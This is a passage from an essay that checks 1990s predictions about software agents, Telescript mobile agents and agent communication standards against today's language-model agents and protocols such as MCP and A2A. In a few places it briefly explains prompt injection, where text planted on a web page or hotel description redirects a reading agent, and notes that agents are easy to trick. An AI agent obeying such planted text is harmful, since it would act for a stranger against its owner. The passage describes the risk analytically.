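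Her doubts were reasonable because the only known way to give a program common sense at the time was for people to write it in, fact by fact. She noted that decades of this work had not produced a single agent on the market. She missed that a program could also learn this knowledge. Even her own agents needed people to choose the features, such as the calendar agent's 32. Modern models convert a message into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which places messages with related meanings close together. They still measure the distance between two situations, but people no longer have to choose the features in advance.

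The rules about when to act have held up better than the learning method. Coding and shopping agents commonly ask before taking actions that are hard to undo, and let their owners decide which actions need approval. Maes and Kozierok suggested almost exactly this by giving each action its own do-it threshold. But owners now usually set limits by the type of action or the amount of money, as with the spending limits in OpenAI's Wallet, and seldom by the agent's confidence.

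Maes's main forecast was that a program would become an active, personal assistant by learning from its user. Such assistants did arrive, but mostly by other means. The forecast about mail came true later than predicted, if any company's product counts. Google's Priority Inbox, introduced in 2010, learned from each person's behaviour which messages mattered to them, though it also used a model based on all users' mail.

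Her claim that untrained people could not cope without agents was wrong. Billions of people with no training learned to use the Web and then smartphones by pointing, tapping and typing into search engines, all forms of the direct manipulation that she thought had to change. In the *Wired* interview she said better interfaces would not solve the problem, but for some 25 years they were the main reason untrained people could cope.

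Negroponte's forecast has not yet been proved right or wrong. He set no deadline, and people now ask chatbots questions they once answered by reading several websites. But they still do most of their own browsing, at least on shopping sites. His comparison to libraries also makes the forecast hard to test, because plenty of people used libraries in 1995.

Maes correctly foresaw one obstacle when she told *Wired* that people would ask who was responsible when an agent bought something its owner did not want, a remark also in Elon University's collection. Decades later, Reece Rogers asked her about that interview for *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* She was as optimistic as ever about agents, but thought that "extremely naive" engineers were neglecting the people who had to use them. She said agents were still easy to trick and users trusted their answers when they should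 not.

### Lanier on adapting to machines, and on advertisers

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, called the idea of agents "both wrong and evil". His main objection, in *Agents of Alienation*, was that people defer to a program if they believe it is smart, begin to think of it as a person, and then limit themselves to what it can represent. He told readers to watch someone using the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, and notice how they contorted themselves to make it look clever.

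There are signs today that people adapt to their software, as Lanier claimed. They learn which phrasings get good answers from a chatbot, and some copy its style. But in the example Lanier chose, software has mostly adapted to people, since a language model accepts untidy notes and half-finished sentences that a Newton could not have handled. His broader claim, that people become lesser versions of themselves, is nearly impossible to check. If an agent seems stupid, that confirms his low opinion of agents, and if it seems intelligent, he can reply that its user has become stupider.

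Lanier wrote that if people saw the world through their agents, advertising would become the art of controlling agents "through bribing, hacking, whatever". In a shorter essay, *My Problem with Agents*, he predicted that advertising agencies would turn into "counter-agent agencies", which would study how agents worked in order to attract them, and that anyone without that knowledge would become invisible.

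On the loose reading, which counts a search engine as an agent, Lanier's forecast that advertisers would try to persuade the program came true within a few years. An industry grew up around getting websites to the top of search results, and businesses that ranked badly became hard to find. On the strict reading, the forecast is undecided. Some companies now write web pages that they hope chatbots will recommend, and attackers use prompt injection, which means planting text that makes a language-model agent follow their instructions. But most advertising money still goes on reaching people. The adverts that OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in early 2026 are also aimed at people. OpenAI put them below the answers, labelled them, and promised that advertisers would have no influence on what the chatbot wrote.

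Another objection, from the Edge interview with Maes, proved more accurate: unless people set up or paid for an agent under their own control, they would get one that belonged to a search engine or a bookseller, and would lose their privacy to it. The recommendation systems that most people use belong to the companies whose products and adverts they recommend, and those companies keep records of what each person looks at.

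### Shneiderman on staying in control

Shneiderman and Maes debated twice in early 1997. The second debate was at a conference run by the computing society ACM, whose announcement (ACM, 1997) summarized the case for direct manipulation: most people want control and a sense of accomplishment, and an autonomous agent doesn't give them either. Shneiderman also thought that talk of intelligent agents encouraged people to blame the computer for failures that were the fault of programmers or operators.

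His alternative was to show people much more at once. He demonstrated FilmFinder, which displayed some 1,500 films as dots, arranged by year and popularity, and let the user narrow them down with sliders. He also plotted the records of 4,700 young offenders and noticed some odd lines of dots, which turned out to represent groups arrested together in drug raids. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns that the eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

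Maes answered that she and Shneiderman were working on different problems. His users were professionals with well-organised data, while hers were untrained people using the Web, which had no structure to display. She also argued that people delegate even jobs they could do themselves, saying that she would not repair her own car however good its controls were. She had chosen tasks where mistakes would do little harm because she believed it would be very hard to make agents that were always right.

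Shneiderman predicted that direct manipulation would remain the main way of using computers, and it did for a quarter of a century. He also expected thousands of items to fill the screen, but ordinary users mostly scroll through a few at a time on a phone. He said that computers should not imitate conversation between people, and he considered commands in ordinary language a failure because the commercial products of the 1980s and early 1990s had disappeared. Chatbots proved him wrong about both. The earlier products had failed because they understood too little, not because people disliked the idea.

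Maes and Shneiderman agreed on the best forecast of their debate. Maes imagined a version of FilmFinder in which an agent learned the user's tastes and highlighted films they might like. Shneiderman would accept clever adaptation "below the table" as long as the part the user saw stayed predictable. Video services later worked in much this way, with a learning system choosing which films to show and the viewer selecting one. But the learning systems belonged to the services, and neither debater discussed what would happen if an agent worked for somebody other than its user.

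### Wired's warning about disappointed customers

In *Wired*'s 1994 Hype List, as Elon University records, Steve Steinberg warned that companies advertising "intelligent agents" risked disappointing customers even more than the database companies had with their promises of plain English. His prediction held up. Bob and the paper clip disappointed many people, and the makers of better products became wary of the word "agent". Firefly's company had originally called itself Agents, Inc., but when Shneiderman searched its website in 1997, he could not find the word "agents" in the description of the service.

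Steinberg's comparison has held up less well than his warning. Software in the 1980s could not handle plain English as promised, but language models later could, and this became their main selling point.

### Nielsen's marks for his own forecasts

Jakob Nielsen, a usability specialist, is one of the few forecasters from the period who have gone back to check their work. He published two papers on future interfaces in the 1990s, the second with Don Gentner. In *Predicting the AI Interface 30 Years Ago* (Nielsen, 2026), he scored 23 predictions from the papers on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. To avoid picking only his successes, he took the predictions from the papers' tables, which listed how future interfaces would differ from existing ones. The 12 predictions from 1993 averaged 71 per cent, as did the 11 from 1996.

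Nielsen acknowledged that marking his own work was a conflict of interest, and he published every score so that readers could disagree. A bigger problem is what the scores measure. He took nothing off for lateness, because nearly every prediction was late. He justified this partly by pointing out that the 1993 paper did not expect a complete system within ten years. But the same paper contained a table in which the new interfaces would reach "everybody" in a generation starting in 1996, and by his own account they took until 2023. He also gave partial credit to predictions that named the wrong means. The verdicts used for Maes and her critics separate these errors:

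| Prediction | Nielsen's score | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers interpret what users want instead of obeying literally | 100% | Language models fill in what a request leaves out | Right but late |
| People describe what they want in words | 95% | Typing a request became the normal way to use AI | Right but late |
| User and computer stop taking turns | 60% | Chatbots take turns strictly, though some agents work in the background | Wrong for the main product |
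| Users program by demonstration and graphical rules | 50% | They describe the program in English and a model writes it | Right outcome by another mechanism |
| Users spend years learning expressive interfaces | 25% | The interface that won needs almost no training | Wrong |

The average also treats the 23 predictions as separate and equally important. Several overlap, since both papers predicted that the computer would share control with its user. One good idea can therefore raise the score more than once, so the papers' identical marks are weak evidence that either was reliable.

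Nielsen is more convincing on why he was wrong. Both papers assumed that computers could act intelligently only on information that people had first labelled and organised in a standard way, an assumption he calls the "schema fallacy". Language models instead learned from ordinary, disorganised text. He also attributes most of his 30-year error to never considering machine learning, a phrase that appears in neither paper.

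Maes's work suggests that this explanation is incomplete. She and Kozierok had built their agents around machine learning by 1993, and they too were wrong about what it would take to produce a capable assistant. They expected a program to learn from a few hundred examples of one person's behaviour, but the programs that succeeded needed a large part of everything people had ever written.

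## Telescript: programs that travel to the shop's computer

Maes's agents stayed on their owner's computer, but General Magic, an Apple spin-off founded in 1990, expected agents to travel to other computers and do business there. In January 1994 the company announced Telescript, its language for writing mobile agents, which move between computers as they run. In the announcement, *Telescript Technologies at Heart of Next-Generation Electronic Services* (1994), chief executive Marc Porat said that people had too much to do and could hand some of it to these agents.

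Jim White, who led much of the design work, gave the fullest version of the forecast in *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996). He described an "electronic marketplace", a public network where programs as well as people could find sellers and buy from them. Buyers would send their agents into it from handheld computers called personal communicators. Outside developers would write the agents, just as they had written the programs that made personal computers worth owning. *Agents On The Loose* (Halfhill and Reinhardt, 1994), an article in *Byte*, gave the example of an agent that would order Intel shares if the price fell below 100.

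White set no date for the marketplace, so the forecast can't be wrong for being late. The closest thing to a date is a remark in IndustryWeek's *General Magic Inc* (2004) that the marketplace might take years. That profile is from late 1994 but carries a later date online. White described the mechanism in great detail, including sample code, so that part is easy to check.

### The agent that waits at the airline

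In one of White's scenes, Chris has to fly to Boston in two weeks. He enters the dates, his choice of airline and his credit card number into a trip-planning program on his communicator, and the program creates an agent. The agent executes Telescript's "go" instruction, which needs a "ticket" stating the destination and the terms of the agent's trip, such as a deadline. The destination is a "place", a program on the airline's computer that admits agents and offers them a service. If the agent's trip succeeds, its next instruction runs there.

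At the airline, the agent uses the "meet" instruction to contact the airline's resident agent. It hands over Chris's details and receives a confirmation number. It then creates a second agent to stay at the airline, returns to Chris's communicator, reports and ends. The second agent sleeps until the day of the return flight, then checks the flight every hour. The airline may charge Chris for this agent's "room and board". When the agent finds a delay, it travels back to the communicator, and Chris learns that he has time to finish his last appointment.

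Telescript could send a program to another computer in the middle of its work, along with all the data it had gathered so far. Computers had been sending each other programs for about 20 years, but they sent them before the programs started running.

White also planned for agents that misbehaved. Each agent and place has an "authority", the person or organisation it represents, which it cannot hide or fake. Whenever an agent moves from one operator's computers to another's, the receiving side checks its authority, with cryptographic proof if necessary. The airline's agent compares Chris's authority with the name on the card before it books. White expected this to deter viruses too, because they depend on anonymity.

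A "permit" limits what an agent may do. The agent's owner, the place it visits and the operator of the surrounding network each issue one, and the agent gets only what all three allow. If the owner allows ten minutes of running time, the operator five and the airline it visits two, the agent has two minutes. Telescript blocks an agent that tries a forbidden instruction and destroys one that exceeds its limit on time, size or computing. White's sample shopping agent therefore uses at most 90 per cent of its allowance on its errand and keeps the rest for the trip home. His examples use permits to limit computing but not the money an agent spends in shops.

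### One message instead of 102

White's first argument for sending programs to the server was that it saved messages. Then as now, one computer usually used another by sending a request and waiting for the reply. Suppose someone wants to delete every file more than two months old from a distant server. Their computer requests a list of files, works out which are old enough, and sends a separate request to delete each one. For n old files, that takes n + 1 requests and as many replies, or 2(n + 1) messages, so 50 old files take 102. An agent that makes the same decisions on the server needs one message to get there, however many files it deletes, and a second if it returns to report.

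How much this matters depends on the connection, as White acknowledged. On a 1990s link where each request and its reply together took half a second, the 51 exchanges would last 25.5 seconds. A six-kilobyte agent would cross a modem line of 14,400 bits per second in about 3.3 seconds, after which the owner could hang up. On a modern connection with a round trip of 20 milliseconds, the 51 exchanges take about one second, so the agent can save no more than that, and the owner doesn't need to hang up. These speeds are illustrative, but the saving shrinks in the same way for any task made up of many small exchanges.

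For *Mobile agent applications*, Milojicic asked five researchers and developers in 1999 about the case for and against mobile agents. Charles Petrie of Stanford University attacked White's argument. He said General Magic had never shown that exchanging messages was less efficient than moving agents, and had wrongly assumed that bandwidth would stay scarce and that homes would keep using one telephone line for both voice and data. Petrie noticed that supporters had begun to recommend mobile agents for the slow edges of the network instead. He thought this would push agents further from mainstream commerce as the edges got faster.

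The figure of 102 messages also depends on the server having very few commands. Four messages are enough if the server accepts a list of files to delete, and two are enough if it accepts a command like "delete everything older than two months".

White answered this with his better argument, which does not depend on slow connections. The owner of a server decides which commands it offers, and a customer of America Online could never persuade the company to install the customer's own software. An agent would bring the missing command with it, so a new service would need only a buyer, not the operator's approval. But the Web removed the same obstacle more simply, because a developer could set up a server and let anyone use it without asking America Online.

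Another of White's scenes shows why that was enough. John wants the lowest price for a particular camera, and 25 camera shops are within reach. His agent visits a directory, then each shop, then returns home, which makes 27 trips, each carrying the whole program. If John's communicator queried the directory and the shops directly, it would need 52 short messages. The agent's advantage is on John's slow phone line, which carries two messages instead of 52. A price-comparison website does not require a program to move, and it also needs only two messages on that line, John's question and the answer.

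Agents can even increase traffic because they grow as they collect data, as Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna pointed out in *Is Code Still Moving Around* (2007). If an agent picks up ten kilobytes at each of the 25 shops and carries it all onward, the network has to move 10 + 20 + ... + 250 = 3,250 kilobytes, compared with 250 if every shop sent its data straight to John. White's agent avoids this by keeping only the three best offers. Carzaniga and colleagues agreed that agents that condense data this way can save a great deal of traffic, for example when looking for the busiest connection in a large network, but they thought such cases were rare.

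Dag Johansen of the University of Tromsø told Milojicic about one of them. His group sent agents of five or six kilobytes to search terabytes of satellite images, and used far less bandwidth than a conventional version of the same program. However, each agent travelled to only one computer. The group had first designed agents that toured several computers, but found that its actual applications seldom needed them to.

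Three IBM researchers, Colin Harrison, David Chess and Aaron Kershenbaum, assessed mobile agents in a 1994 paper, *Mobile Agents: Are They a Good Idea?* White cited it as making the case for moving programs while they run, but that case was cautious. The researchers found no single overwhelming advantage, and almost nothing that mobile agents could do and other methods could not. They liked the prospect of one general framework that would support a great many services. That is a reasonable argument for a framework everybody already has, but it gives nobody a reason to install it first. Chess later admitted, in a remark that Petrie quoted, that he had trouble finding any reason for agents that make several hops, except that they would be "a way cool thing to play with".

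### Strangers' programs on the shop's computer

White's marketplace would work only if every shop ran Telescript and accepted strangers' programs. David Kotz of Dartmouth College, who built mobile agents himself, told Milojicic why many would refuse. Kotz ran a Web server because he wanted people to see what was on it, but he had no reason to let them use his machine to calculate the digits of pi. He had invited organisations around the world to open their computers to one another's agents, and only five people had agreed. He thought a seller might take the risk if it brought in customers. But shops could already attract customers with a Web page, without running anyone else's code.

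Permits were meant to protect the host computer from visiting agents, and Kotz believed that researchers had solved most of that problem, at least in theory. Protecting the agent from the host was much harder. White's sample shopping agent carries the highest price its owner will pay. Telescript stops other agents from reading that figure, but whoever controls the host can read its memory, see that the customer would pay $500, and charge that much.

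Vigna (2004), in *Mobile Agents*, listed ten reasons why the technology had failed. One was that an agent cannot keep a secret on somebody else's machine. Another was that a dishonest host could "brainwash" the agent by rewriting its code, and its owner would get the blame for what it did next. So an authority could establish who had sent an agent, but not that the agent was still following the sender's instructions. Researchers tried to encrypt agents so that a host could run them without understanding them. According to Kotz, Gray and Rus (2002), in *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research*, this worked only for certain kinds of polynomials, not for programs in general.

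Roth (2004), in *Obstacles to the Adoption of Mobile Agents*, observed that the only mobile agents in wide use were malware. The main obstacle for legitimate agents such as White's was that they needed permission from every shop they visited, whereas a worm spreads without the host's permission.

### The rise and fall of PersonaLink

At least fifteen large companies licensed General Magic's technology, including Apple, AT&T, France Telecom, Fujitsu, Motorola, NTT, Philips and Sony. General Magic's first communicator, the Sony Magic Link, went on sale in September 1994, two years late (Coates and Rachleff 2007, *General Magic*). It cost about $800. On the day Sony introduced it, AT&T opened PersonaLink, a network for Telescript agents, at an introductory price of $9.95 a month (AT&T 1994).

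PersonaLink's agents did much less than Chris's. They sorted incoming mail by sender or subject, looked up other subscribers' addresses and forwarded urgent messages to a pager. AT&T planned a shopping mall for late 1994, initially with four stores, and promised to add travel reservations later. In a General Magic press release, Porat called the launch a "down payment" on the electronic marketplace.

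The marketplace did not develop. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T May Unplug PersonaLink Network* (April 1996) reported that the service had attracted little business and that no other commercial online service used Telescript. That July, AT&T (1996) announced that it would close PersonaLink on 30 August as part of a move from its own closed networks to the Internet. On the same day, General Magic (1996) announced that subscribers would get an Internet mail program and a Web browser instead.

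In Pen-Based Computing's interview *Speaking With General Magic's Jim White* (1995), White explained that General Magic had turned to telephone companies because in 1990 it could imagine no other way to build a public network. By late 1995 he was sure that the Internet would be central to the electronic marketplace, and General Magic had just put its development tools online, free for non-commercial use. It hoped that websites would install Telescript so that agents could visit them, but few had any reason to. The company later moved into voice services and closed in September 2002.

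PersonaLink's failure is weak evidence against mobile agents, since its subscribers hardly had a chance to use any. The price of the device and the closed network could explain the failure on their own. Later events are stronger evidence. The programming language Java, released in 1995, made mobile agents easy to build, and by 2000 a list kept at the University of Stuttgart contained 72 systems for building them. Carzaniga and colleagues considered Telescript more sophisticated than nearly all of these. With so many attempts, one bad product or partner could no longer explain a lack of success. Yet Nwana and Ndumu could find no clear application that depended on mobile agents, and the field's main conference met for the last time in 2002. In 1999 even Danny Lange, General Magic's director of agent technology, conceded to Milojicic that conventional methods could do almost everything mobile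 agents could, and by then he was working on voice agents.

### What became of White's scenes

White's customers got most of what he promised them, but not from travelling agents.

| What White described | How people get it now | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An agent waits at the airline and reports a delay | The airline or a travel app sends a message to the traveller's phone | Right outcome by another mechanism |
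| An agent visits 25 shops and reports the three lowest prices | A central website collects the offers | Right outcome by another mechanism |
| A romantic comedy is ready to watch every Friday | A streaming service suggests films and sends them on request | Right outcome by another mechanism |
| One agent orders the film and a pizza and reminds both guests | Mostly through separate services | Undecided |
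| Shops let buyers' agents run on their computers | Hardly any do | Wrong |

The flight alert shows why the simpler method won. The airline knows about the delay first and has the passenger's number, so it can send one message immediately. White's agent checks once an hour, so Chris could hear the news almost an hour late, and the airline would have had to host a dormant program for every passenger who wanted the service. White assumed that operators would be slow to add such services themselves, but airlines had good reason to keep passengers informed and could do it cheaply.

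The Friday evening scene, with its weekly film and pizza, is the most ambitious because the agent combines services from companies that have made no arrangement with each other. White thought this showed the full power of mobile agents. Shopping for an occasion at Target through ChatGPT is similar, but everything comes from one retailer. Language-model agents that use ordinary websites could in principle order the film and the pizza every week. As with Janca's purchase forecast, it is still unclear whether many people will let them.

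White also predicted in the Pen-Based Computing interview that the Internet would become "agent-enabled one way or another", with or without Telescript. That has happened, on either reading of "agent", but the prediction could hardly have been wrong, because he gave no date or mechanism.

Programs did end up travelling, but from the shop to the customer's computer. White said that Java's small programs came out of the network to the user, while his Telescript agents went into it. He thought Java's programs were impressive mainly for what they could show on the screen. Today nearly every online shop sends JavaScript, which is a different language from Java, to run in the customer's browser. Browser makers could confine this code, and customers accepted it because it came with a page they had asked to see.

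### Agents in the provider's cloud

Many language-model agents now run on their suppliers' computers, so users can set a task, close their laptops and read the result later. White wanted this for people whose devices were only occasionally online. He was right that it would be useful, and it remains so even though most devices are now always online. Johansen's prediction in 1999 was even closer. He told Milojicic that most people would use smartphones and send ready-made agents from them into the network, and that the agents need not run on the phone.

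But a cloud agent stays in its supplier's data centre and exchanges requests and replies with the shop's website, which is the arrangement White set out to replace. Jeff Bradshaw and Colin Harrison, of the IBM paper, foresaw something very like this at a discussion of mobile agents in September 2000. Kotz and colleagues report that the two expected software authors to install their programs with a hosting company, and people to use them over the Internet. The group concluded overall that the future of mobile agents was "not specifically *as* mobile agents".

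Keeping the agent off the shop's computer also removes part of the security problem. The shop never runs the agent's code, so it cannot search the agent's memory for the owner's highest price. The owner has to trust the agent's supplier instead of every shop. But a dishonest shop can still try to change what the agent does through prompt injection, which doesn't require altering its code.

White's permits and authorities have held up better than his travelling programs. Suppliers now restrict which files and websites an agent can reach and how long it can run. Owners can also cap its spending, which White's examples did not cover. Companies are still working on ways for a shop to check whom an agent represents. White correctly worked out what a stranger's agent would have to prove and what limits it would need, though this doesn't show that anyone copied Telescript, because operating systems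 had permissions long before it.

Moving programs to the data has also survived, on a smaller scale. If a language-model agent deletes 50 files one command at a time, the model has to process each reply before it issues the next command, which is slow and expensive. Agents therefore often write a short script and run it where the files are. White's calculation still applies, but the bottleneck is now the model instead of the phone line. Cloud companies also move whole running programs from one machine to another. In *Mobile agents*, Johansen (2004) guessed that mobility would spread once Web services were commonplace, and in this sense it did. But these programs move between machines with a single owner, so nobody has to agree to run a stranger's program.

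An agent can now look for a camera in a hundred shops because it can read their websites. In 1995 White told Pen-Based Computing that this was impossible. A person who saw "War and Peace" on a Web page would know it was a book, he said, but an agent would not, so it could not ask a hundred sites for a product below a certain price. Telescript could carry an agent to all of those sites but gave it no way to understand their pages. Many researchers in the 1990s thought that programs would first need a common language.

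## A common language for agents built by different makers

In the 1990s the usual answer to White's "War and Peace" problem was to have people write information in a form that programs could use. General Magic wanted everyone to write agents in Telescript. Most researchers preferred to let makers choose their own programming languages and to standardise only an agent communication language and ontologies. An agent communication language is a fixed set of message types, such as "ask" and "tell". An ontology is an agreed list of the concepts in a field and their meanings, written so that programs can use it. With both in place, one company's agent could book a flight through another company's agent, even if nobody had designed the two to work together.

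Hermans believed in 1996 that many developers had already settled on a language, and he cited HTML, the format of Web pages, as evidence that a good enough standard could emerge in two to three years. He expected the outlines of the most important agent standards to be clear between 1998 and 2000, and agents from different applications to start dealing with each other around the turn of the century. Singh and Huhns (1997) wrote more vaguely in *Internet-Based Agents* that the day was approaching when agents doing their users' bidding would populate the Web.

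Two groups did most of the work on a common language. An American military research programme produced KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, in the early 1990s. In 1996 Leonardo Chiariglione, who had led the MPEG committee that set standards for digital video, started the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) to repeat that success with agents. In *A guided tour to FIPA*, Chiariglione (1997) wrote that its members planned to publish their first specifications by the end of 1997 and had chosen travel assistance as one of four applications to design for.

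### How two agents would book a flight

The traveller's agent first has to find a travel broker. In FIPA's design, companies register their agents with a directory that works like the Yellow Pages. The traveller's agent searches the directory for travel brokers and gets back their names and network addresses. The directory doesn't have to check that the brokers still exist.

The agent then sends a message. Finin, Fritzson and colleagues (1994), in *KQML as an Agent Communication Language*, gave the example of a query about the price of IBM shares. An invented query about an air fare would look much the same:

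```
(ask-one
  :sender    travel-assistant
  :receiver  airline-agent
  :language  Prolog
  :ontology  air-travel
  :content   "fare(london, boston, Fare)")
```

The opening word is the message type. "Ask-one" means the sender wants a single answer to a question. "Ask-all" would request every answer, and "subscribe" would request a new message whenever the answer changed. The next two lines name the sender and the receiver. The language line shows that the question is in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and the ontology line identifies the list that defines words such as "fare". The last line is the question itself, where "Fare" with a capital letter is the blank for the airline's agent to fill in.

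KQML covered everything except that last line. The software that delivered a message ignored the content, except to find where it began and ended. Makers could therefore use KQML with any content language, but two agents could both use KQML correctly and still not understand each other.

The ontology was supposed to close that gap by giving both agents the same definitions. "First leg", for example, means one thing to an airline and another to a relay team. In its travel specification, FIPA (2000) divided a trip into segments and each segment into links, such as a single flight. Every link has an origin, a departure time, a destination and an arrival time. If a traveller flies from London to Boston by way of Dublin, the first leg is the link from London to Dublin, and both agents know where to find its departure time.

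FIPA also worked through an example of a complete booking. A traveller's agent asks a broker for a trip from Frankfurt to Dublin. The broker refuses because Germany has two Frankfurts, and returns the ontology's error for ambiguous places. The agent asks again with "Frankfurt am Main", receives a plan that uses Lufthansa, and reserves it.

The example contains several mistakes. FIPA wanted country codes to follow the international standard, but the example gives Frankfurt the code for Georgia and Dublin the code for France. When the broker later recommends Dublin's botanic gardens, the country code is Iran's. The latest departure date, in 1997, gives the month as 19. These are only slips in a sample, but FIPA's members were the experts, and a travel company's staff would probably have been no more careful. A shared ontology fixes what a code means but can't stop somebody from entering the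 wrong one, whereas a human travel agent would have known which Dublin the customer meant.

### The standards came on time

FIPA's members ratified their first specifications in October 1997, as planned. *A World Of Peers*, the founder's own account, describes a trial in January 1999 in which four companies connected agent systems written in different programming languages and running on different hardware. The systems worked together, although all were on one local network. *Experiences in the use of FIPA agent technologies* (2000) describes another test, in which an EU-funded project built the travel application with agents for the traveller, the broker and the travel companies.

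Hermans was therefore right that the outlines of the standards would be clear by 2000, but agents from different makers did not begin to cooperate on the open Web. That makes the forecast a mechanism failure, although the language was more complete than the ontologies. FIPA knew of no established ontology for travel and acknowledged that its own could not yet describe a hotel.

The language KQML let makers add message types, and it split into dialects. FIPA tried to prevent this in its own language by formally defining each type in terms of what the sender believes and intends. An agent could "inform" another of something only if it believed the statement and did not think the other already believed it. Nobody could test from outside whether an agent followed this rule, because a program's beliefs are not visible in its messages. The rule also assumed that agents are honest, which is a poor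 assumption when they bargain.

FIPA carried on for years with little effect on the Web. It became a standards committee of the engineering society IEEE in June 2005, according to the University of Bologna's *Standardisation Activity*. In January 2012 it approved another standard, a template for documenting how developers design software, according to the university's *History*. Dignum and Dignum (2020) wrote in *Agents are Dead. Long live Agents!* that research on agent communication languages had "totally disappeared". After more than 25 years in the field, they concluded that agents had not delivered on their promise in electronic commerce or Web services.

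### What two builders of agents expected in 1999

Nwana and Ndumu had foreseen the trouble. They had built a travel assistant and a toolkit for cooperating agents at BT, and they took part in FIPA, so they were criticising their own work as well as other people's. They used the example of a trip from England to the American East Coast to show the remaining obstacles.

| Obstacle | The difficulty in 1999 | What language-model agents do in 2026 |
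|---|---|---|
| Discovery | People had to compile and update the directories of agents | Use search engines |
| Communication | The message types were vague, and nobody knew how to test whether an agent used them properly | Put ordinary language inside simple message formats |
| Ontology | Somebody had to define every concept explicitly, and whole industries had to agree | Infer the meaning from context |
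| Old software | Each booking system needed rewriting, a separate translator or an added layer of code | Use the screens made for people, or an added layer of code |
| Monitoring | News of a strike came in ordinary language, which agents could not interpret | Read the news |

Nwana and Ndumu were satisfied only with the methods agents use to plan and coordinate their work, and they pointed out that researchers had known most of those before 1994. Overall, they saw little progress since then. Hardly any systems of cooperating agents were in use. One of the few that had reached field trials, for air traffic control at Sydney airport, had been dropped, partly because of old software and politics. They blamed researchers for refining logical theories of belief and intention while leaving ontologies to others.

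They also predicted in their review that FIPA's language would fail or have only "limited and short-lived success", and they were right. They expected agents to live up to their promise gradually, without the revolution that the press had advertised. Progress was slow, as they expected, but they gave no date, so this was a safe forecast. It was also less gradual than they expected, since very little changed for the ordinary traveller for two decades, and then language models removed several of the obstacles within a few years.

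Nwana and Ndumu were also right about which obstacle mattered most, but wrong about how to remove it. They called it naive to hope for open systems of agents on the Web without tackling the ontology problem, and suggested writing special-purpose ontologies for particular tasks. Even for reading the news, they thought the key was a rich enough ontology. Language models arguably tackled the problem by learning what words mean, but nobody defined each concept explicitly for them, which is how Nwana and Ndumu had described the work.

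### Lucy, Pete and the Semantic Web

Two years later, the inventor of the Web and two colleagues proposed putting the definitions on the Web itself (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001, *The Semantic Web*). They imagined a brother and sister, Pete and Lucy, whose mother needs physical therapy. Lucy's agent gets the prescription from the doctor's agent, looks for well-rated clinics within 20 miles that the mother's insurance covers, and compares their free appointments with the family's diaries. Pete dislikes the result because he would have to drive across town in rush hour, so his agent searches again with stricter limits.

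To make this possible, Web pages would contain hidden statements with three parts, like the subject, verb and object of a sentence, such as "Dr Hartman", "works at", "this clinic". Each part would have its own Web-style identifier, so that an agent could distinguish an address meaning a postal location from an address meaning a speech. This design needed less agreement than FIPA's. One site could use "zip code" and another "postal code", as long as somebody published a statement that the two were equivalent. The clinic's office manager would add the hidden statements with off-the-shelf software. Agents would understand data prepared this way, "not human speech and writings".

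Berners-Lee and colleagues expected significant new functions "in the near future". Six years later, one of those colleagues, Hendler (2007), observed in *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?* that there had been much talk about agents but few real-world implementations. McBurney and Luck (2007) replied in *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!* that agent technologies were everywhere. Both statements could be true, because techniques from agent research can be common inside other software while agents like Lucy's remain rare.

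Parts of the Semantic Web did catch on where site owners had something to gain. In 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for things like products, prices and opening hours. Shops adopted it because search engines could then show their prices and ratings. Airlines and hotels put similar labels in confirmation e-mails, which let mail programs add a trip to the customer's calendar. Berners-Lee and colleagues had predicted almost exactly that. But the programs that read these labels mostly belonged to search engines and mail services. Nobody yet owned a personal agent that could read a clinic's free appointments, so clinics had little reason to label them, and without such labels developers had little reason to build the agents.

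### Reading pages written for people

Berners-Lee and colleagues thought labels were necessary because a program would have to be very complex to manage without them. To find out from an ordinary Web page where Hendler took his doctorate, it would have to guess that the answer might be in a biography and then understand the English. They were right, since the large language models that can now do this are very complex. But a few companies could pay to build those models and use them on every page, whereas labels required millions of site owners to add them and keep them up to date.

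A language model interprets "first leg" from how people use the phrase rather than by looking up an entry, and the surrounding conversation about flights makes the travel meaning far more likely than the sporting one. It treats "zip code" and "postal code" as equivalent for the same reason, without a published statement that they are. It would probably also place FIPA's Dublin in Ireland, regardless of the country code.

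This flexibility can cause errors. FIPA's broker stopped when "Frankfurt" could mean either of two cities. A language model may choose the larger one, which is usually correct, and never mention the other. Many of the models in Visa's shopping test failed because they requested too little information. Ordinary language also makes prompt injection possible, because a model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's Web page in the same form. A KQML agent could receive false information, but a sentence hidden in a hotel description could not give it new instructions.

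### What today's protocols fix

Agents that can read still benefit from agreed ways to connect. The AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, in November 2024 to connect language-model applications with outside tools and data. An airline that offers a flight search through MCP runs a small program called a server. When an agent connects, the server sends a list of its tools, giving each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the inputs it accepts, such as two airports and a date. The agent sends back the name of a tool with the inputs filled in, and the server returns the result.

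MCP standardises how this exchange works, but it doesn't define a flight, a fare or a leg. The model decides from the description whether a tool is useful, what to enter and what the answer means. If one airline calls an input "origin" and another calls it "from", the model has to work out that they mean the same thing. An MCP server is also a modern version of the added layer of code that Nwana and Ndumu listed as one way to connect old software.

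Google announced Agent2Agent, or A2A, in April 2025. It lets agents delegate work to other agents, which is closer to what FIPA intended. Each agent publishes a "card" that lists its address, its skills and how to log in. Another agent can then send it a task, which moves through a fixed set of states, such as "working", "input required" and "completed". The messages can contain text, files or structured data. If an A2A travel agent can't tell which Frankfurt the customer means, it can mark the task "input required" and ask. It doesn't need a predefined error for ambiguous places, because the other agent can read the question.

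In 1999, Nwana and Ndumu asked whether agents could do without elaborate message types if developers standardised only the procedures for working together, but they did not answer the question.

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all adopted MCP in 2025, and there were more than 10,000 public MCP servers when Anthropic handed the protocol to a foundation that December. By 2026 it was a normal way to give an agent access to a company's software. Hermans's two to three years was a reasonable estimate of how long a good enough standard would take, but the useful standard came almost three decades after he wrote. More than 150 organisations had declared support for A2A by 2026. That is weaker evidence of adoption, since declaring support takes little effort, and FIPA too had 56 members in 17 countries at the start of 2000.

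### Late, or wrong about the means?

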